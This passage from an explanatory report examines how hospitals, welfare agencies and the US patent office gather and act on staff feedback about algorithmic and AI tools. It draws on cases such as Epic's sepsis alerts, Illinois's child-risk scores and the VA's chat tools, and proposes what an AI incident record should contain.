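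Unlike a single examiner, a recognised union has a right under American law to information it needs for bargaining, which might include a tool's error rate. It can also file a grievance in its own name and repeat a member's complaint without identifying the member. Examiners still have the online forum and the office's surveys, but management writes the survey questions and summaries. Management had also made little use of earlier answers about AI.

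Union reports are often biased, but losing them does not leave a neutral sample. The remaining feedback comes from people willing to complain alone, who may be the angriest, the closest to retirement or the bravest.

Institutions can also fail to consult the organisations that speak for the people affected. Liao reports that the Australian department did not consult care providers or consumer advocates before removing the override. These groups would probably have raised motor neurone disease.

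### Management's better reasons

Governments remove discretion to reduce inconsistency as well as to avoid criticism. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the Australian department, told the Senate that under the old system people with similar needs got very different packages depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, about 20–25% of approved packages were at level four, the highest, but in some areas the figure was as high as 60%. Differences in age and health could explain part of that gap but are unlikely to explain all of it, so some assessors were probably misjudging many cases.

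This is a strong argument against unlimited discretion and a weaker one against allowing any overrides. A department could allow overrides with written reasons and investigate the offices that use them far more than others. It could also compare the levels that two assessors' answers produce for the same person, because a fixed rule gives consistent results only if assessors answer consistently.

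The second reason is money. When the budget is fixed, raising one client's level makes others wait longer, and assessors do not meet the people who are waiting. The government cites about A$4 billion left unspent in people's accounts under the old programme as proof that assessors were too generous. That may be part of the explanation, but money can also go unspent because nobody is available to provide the care. During the March interview, listeners texted the presenter to say they could not find a provider. Rae suspected that they were in a different programme, though he agreed that demand was putting providers under pressure.

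Some complaints also turn out to be mistaken about the cause when someone looks into them. The presenter had spoken to Gaynor, whose husband has motor neurone disease. His care had dropped from 14 hours a week to nine and a half after the new assessment, and she could not get him out of bed on her own. Rae replied that a reassessment can't reduce anyone's budget. The presenter then suggested that the budget had stayed the same while prices had gone up, and Rae agreed that this would be a separate issue. If that is what happened, the algorithm didn't cause this serious loss of care, but a tally of complaints about the tool would still have counted it.

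People who are hostile to algorithms, or frightened by the Robodebt comparison, will make more mistakes of this kind. A manager who has looked into 50 complaints and found that 40 were about prices can reasonably give the next one less weight. The Australian department promised to monitor the algorithm's results and invited feedback from the assessors' employers, so it may have similar grounds for discounting complaints, but it would have to publish its findings before anyone else could rely on them.

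## How institutions act on staff feedback

In April 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported that Epic's sepsis model was raising too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts. It had admitted its first COVID-19 patient only three or four weeks earlier.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later checked part of the nurses' complaint in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. They counted the model's alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, using the same alert threshold everywhere. Three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 953 alerts a day among 10,159 patients, or 9%. Three weeks after, they had 1,363 a day among 6,634 patients, or 21%.

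The alert rate rose partly because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the cancellations would have raised the rate only to 14% (953 out of 6,634). The other 410 alerts a day came from patients who were sicker than before, or from the model reacting to a disease it had not been trained on.

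The nurses were right that alerts had surged. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct, and some may have been. They point out that hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts mainly for bacterial infections, so even a correct alert about a COVID-19 patient could lead to unsuitable steps.

The hospital reasonably switched off the alerts without waiting for any of this analysis. It could easily switch them back on, and it was probably giving up little, given how poorly the model did in Michigan's own tests. A hospital that counts alerts every day could spot such a surge without relying on overworked nurses to report it. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, recommends that a committee with technical and clinical expertise set up regular monitoring with the software's developers.

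### Illinois drops a child-welfare tool

In December 2017 the Illinois child-welfare agency ended Rapid Safety Feedback, a $366,000 program that rated children named in calls to the abuse hotline on their risk of death or severe injury over the next two years. The agency's director, Beverly Walker, said that the program "didn't seem to be predicting much", according to the Associated Press (2017).

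Capitol Fax's *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (2017) quotes the Chicago Tribune's finding that alerts had alarmed and overwhelmed caseworkers. The software gave more than 4,100 children a score of 90% or higher and 369 children under nine a score of 100%, but several children died in high-profile cases with little warning from it. The Chronicle of Social Change lists the caseworkers' alarm as one of three factors behind the decision to scrap the program.

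The percentages could not have been the probabilities they appeared to be. If 4,100 children each had at least a 90% chance of death or severe injury, about 3,700 of them would have died or been severely injured within two years. Eckerd Connects, which supplied the program, replied that a score measured how closely a child's case resembled past cases, not the probability of harm. It said it had corrected the wording on the agency's screens, which it called confusing.

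The caseworkers had good reason to complain, but the scores could still have ranked children usefully even though their label was misleading. To find out, the agency would have had to compare the scores of children who later came to serious harm with those of other children. Walker's stated reason was that the program had missed "the bad cases". Even a good tool would miss some deaths because they are so rare, so a few notorious cases are weak evidence about how well it ranked children.

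Eckerd Connects also blamed errors in the agency's data, which it said the agency had acknowledged. It said it had recommended the scores for experienced, specially trained reviewers, not for frontline caseworkers. Both explanations serve the vendor's interests, but the agency set out to change how it indexed and linked its investigations, which suggests that it also saw a problem with its records. Errors in those records would have distorted the caseworkers' judgments as well as the software's scores.

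### Japan tests a tool against senior staff

Japan's Children and Families Agency asked staff for their judgement before deploying an AI tool meant to help local child-welfare centres decide whether to remove a child from an abusive home. In March 2025 the agency postponed the tool because it had been wrong in about 60% of test cases (Sakamaki, 2025, *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse*).

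For the test, ten local authorities supplied 100 past cases. The testers compared the tool's risk scores with the opinions of senior staff who routinely make such decisions. They also timed staff entering cases and asked how burdensome this was.

"Wrong" here means that the tool disagreed with the senior staff, who may have been wrong themselves. But if both sides simply answer yes or no, exactly one of them is wrong in each disagreement, so with a disagreement rate of 60%, at least one side must have been wrong often. For the tool to have been right in 90 of the 100 cases, the senior staff would have to have been wrong in at least 50. The people who run child protection could be wrong that often, but it is much more likely that the tool was poor.

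The sample was small and the authorities had volunteered the cases, so the true rate of disagreement could easily be ten points higher or lower, but that would not change the decision. The agency got its answer from 100 old cases before any caseworker had to use the tool, while Illinois found out from alerts about real children.

Sakamaki reports that the Children and Families Agency still wanted AI tools to reduce the centres' paperwork. In January, the agency's *Notice of Procurement* (2026) invited bids for work that includes nationwide AI tools for the centres.

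### The patent office's test unit

The US patent office has a standing group that could test its AI search in a similar way. GAO describes a research and development unit, created in November 2022, that tests changes to patent examination under controlled conditions. Its members are experienced examiners from every technical area who serve in rotation, and in 2024 there were 36 of them.

Applicants must list earlier documents relevant to their invention, and one of the unit's projects followed up a complaint from examiners that some lists were too long to review properly in the time available. Between March and May 2024, the unit's members filled in 236 surveys about lists they had reviewed. Of the lists with more than 100 documents, about 29% took less than an hour to review, but about 41% took three to four hours. Examiners have about 20 hours on average for a whole application, so the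 complaint was justified for many long lists, but not all.

The unit then ran an experiment to see whether the lists affected decisions. Some examiners did their own search before reading the applicant's list. Others read the list only after deciding whether the invention deserved a patent. In preliminary results, about 93% of those who read the list last did not change their decision.

The same design would suit the AI search that examiners now have to run. An examiner would search without it, reach a decision, then open the AI tool's results and record whether they changed the decision. If 36 examiners did this for six applications each and the AI results changed 7% of the decisions, the true figure would probably be between about 4% and 10%. Reviewers would also need to check whether the changes were improvements.

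GAO describes no such test. A separate board of senior officials oversees new initiatives, but officials told GAO that the board would assess existing ones only if they were relevant to its current work. In an earlier pilot, now closed, quality specialists did their own searches on randomly chosen applications and gave examiners feedback on theirs. The specialists could have used the same searches to judge the AI tool.

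The unit's members are senior and make up about 0.4% of the office's examiners, so their results may not hold for beginners, whom an AI search might help more or mislead more. The office plans to hire about 900 examiners this fiscal year and 1,100 the next, according to *USPTO rolls out advanced AI tools as hiring ramps back up* (Robertson, 2026). These recruits will learn the job with the AI search already compulsory, so they will have no earlier way of working to compare it with.

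Robertson also reports that in March 2026 officials promised examiners new AI tools for searching prior art within weeks. The pilot that offered applicants an AI search was still open then, and the USPTO had announced it as a test of how effective its internal AI tool was at searching before examination. If the new tools rely on the same technology, the office decided to deploy them before the test was over.

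### Laws, guidance and contracts

Most of the formal channels give staff a chance to be heard. Fewer of them oblige anyone to find out whether a tool works.

| Channel | Does it require a test? | Does it require anyone to hear staff? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Yes, by the maker; employers must monitor the system in use | Employers must inform staff, which is less than consulting them |
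| German works councils | No, but the council's expert can ask for evidence | Yes |
| US federal memo, for high-impact AI | Yes, before and during use | Yes |
| Proposed rights for clinicians to override AI | No | Only in the case at hand |
| Union contracts | Rarely | Often |

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many used to hire people, monitor their performance or decide who gets public benefits. The maker must test a system before selling it. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using one at work, put trained people in charge of overseeing it, monitor how it runs and report serious incidents. The overseers must be able to disregard or override its output. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

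The Act may still not cover much of what staff complain about. An employer can meet its duty to inform staff by sending a memo, and software that adds up a ward's nursing hours may not count as high-risk.

German works councils, which employees elect to represent them in private companies, have a stronger position. Since 2021, German law has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, so the council need not prove that it needs one. The employer normally pays for the expert, who would know to ask for the tool's error rate on local cases as well as the vendor's AUC. If no local error rate exists, the employer doesn't have to run a test, but it would have to admit this to the council, which also has a say over software that can monitor staff. Public employees, including many caseworkers, elect staff councils under separate laws.

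American federal agencies have the most demanding rules on paper. A 2025 memo from the White House budget office covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as health and safety. Agencies must test such a tool before deployment, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its users, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They must also consult users and take their feedback into account. But these duties apply only if the agency itself classifies the tool as high-impact.

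Nurses' unions and some American legislators want clinicians to have a legal right to override AI. Such a right would have helped Melissa Beebe, who felt bound to follow a sepsis alert she disagreed with. It would do little for a nurse whose next shift is understaffed because of an acuity score, since she can't override a staffing budget. The hospital would also learn nothing about the tool unless somebody recorded the overrides and checked a sample of them. The review route planned in Australia for aged-care decisions has the same weakness, because it will handle exceptional cases one at a time.

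Union contracts mostly promise notice and discussion. Neither Kaiser Permanente's offer of paid discussion time nor Keck Medicine's memo to its nurses required the employer to show that its acuity score was accurate. Politico's contract went further because its AI standards let the arbitrator consider errors. A nurses' union could get a similar effect with a contract that requires a yearly check of the acuity tool, like the one UCLA Health does, and gives both sides the results.

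### No place to report AI errors

The health service for American veterans is an example of what happens to a tool that an agency does not classify as high-impact. Its staff can use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, with patients' information. In January 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs' Office of Inspector General (VA OIG, 2026) warned that the service had no formal mechanism to identify and track the risks of generative AI. It published its full findings in June in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

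The service's existing system for reporting medical errors and near misses receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for mentions of AI and found none. The form had no category for AI. In 2025 the service's patient safety centre had asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, to add one, but no decision followed. A safety manager may also file an incident under what happened to the patient, such as a wrong dose, and never record that a chatbot drafted the note. The centre's head of AI told the inspectors, "We don't have the best answer yet."

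Zero reports out of 180,000 is weak evidence of safety. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5% of sentences contained invented material, and 44% of those inventions could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. If errors are spread at random, about one in eight 20-sentence notes would contain at least one such invention. Clinicians may have caught most of them before signing, but nobody could check, because the service could not tell which notes AI had helped to write, or even how often staff used the chat tools for clinical work.

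Staff discussed the tools in a forum on the department's Microsoft Teams site, called "VA GPT feedback & discussion", which had 10,997 active users and 1,303 posts and replies in 90 days. They also shared 135 prompts, the instructions they give a chatbot, through an app there, and the inspectors classed 79 of them as clinical. The office running the forum had not coordinated with the patient safety centre when it introduced the tools. An inspector or safety officer who read the posts might well have found the errors missing from the official system.

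The department's leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed each user's responsibility. VA OIG rejects the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text that can go into a patient's record. Most of the clinical prompts that staff shared asked the chat tools for much the same work as a dedicated AI scribe, which the department had already classified as high-impact and given the full set of safeguards. One leader said the official guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The budget office memo does tell agencies to remove needless bureaucracy, so the leaders had some basis for their view.

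The department responded quickly to the January warning by giving the patient safety centre a seat on its AI assessment subcommittee, and the centre planned to add an AI category to the reporting system and teach staff to recognise AI errors. The health service aimed to carry out all three of the inspectors' recommendations by April 2027, about 15 months after the first warning.

### What a usable record contains

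A new category on a form will produce a count of AI incidents, with the same weaknesses as any other complaint total. Judging the tool requires a more detailed record. The table uses an invented entry about an acuity score.

| What to record | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The case | Patient's record number, ward, date and time | A reviewer can open the chart |
| The tool's version and settings | Version 4.2, local settings of 1 March | A fault in an old version may be gone |
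| The worker's judgement, made before seeing the output | 14 hours of nursing next shift | The tool has not influenced it |
| The tool's output | 9 hours | It shows the size and direction of the gap |
| The reason for disagreeing | Continuous bladder irrigation, which has no field in the chart | A reviewer can check whether the tool had that fact |
| The reporter | A code number | A reviewer can ask questions without telling her manager who she is |

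A record of staff feedback should include the tool's version, because tools change, as Epic's sepsis model has. For a chatbot, it should also include the prompt, because a different prompt can produce a different answer from the same model.

Who gets blamed for a decision can depend on whether staff made it before or after using an AI tool. In Mie Prefecture, Japan, staff decided to leave a child at home and then used a tool that put the need to take the child into care at 39%. The child died a year later. News coverage in 2023 emphasised the score, and many readers concluded that staff had trusted it when they made their decision. A record of when staff made the decision and when they used the tool would have made the order clear.

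Staff can record their own judgement quickly if the software asks for it before showing the tool's output. They don't need to do this for every case. If 100 nurses each rated one randomly chosen patient per shift, three shifts a week for 48 weeks, the hospital would have 14,400 ratings a year, nearly as many as UCLA Health has collected since 2021. Choosing patients at random also brings in cases where the nurse and the tool agree, which a two-stage audit needs.

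The reason for a disagreement should be specific if possible, but the form should also accept "I'm worried about this patient". Nurses' worry predicted deterioration well at the Mayo Clinic, and a form that accepted only checkable facts would not record it. Reviewers can analyse the two kinds of reason separately.

Protecting the reporter is the hardest part of acting on staff feedback. In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommended voluntary, "blinded" reporting of AI safety events, which hides the reporter's identity. Full anonymity would prevent reviewers from asking follow-up questions and from finding the few people whose overrides of the AI are usually right. Giving each reporter a code number allows both, provided that someone outside the reporter's chain of command, such as a patient safety office, keeps the list of names.

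Management can undo protections for staff who report AI errors by penalizing misuse of the tools. The veterans' health service's plan for its chat tools includes penalties for inappropriate use, but the guidance defining appropriate clinical use is not due until April 2027. To report an invented diagnosis in a note she drafted with a chatbot, a nurse would have to disclose her own use of it without knowing whether that use was allowed. The service could remove much of the risk by promising not to punish staff for uses they report themselves, except in cases of deliberate harm.
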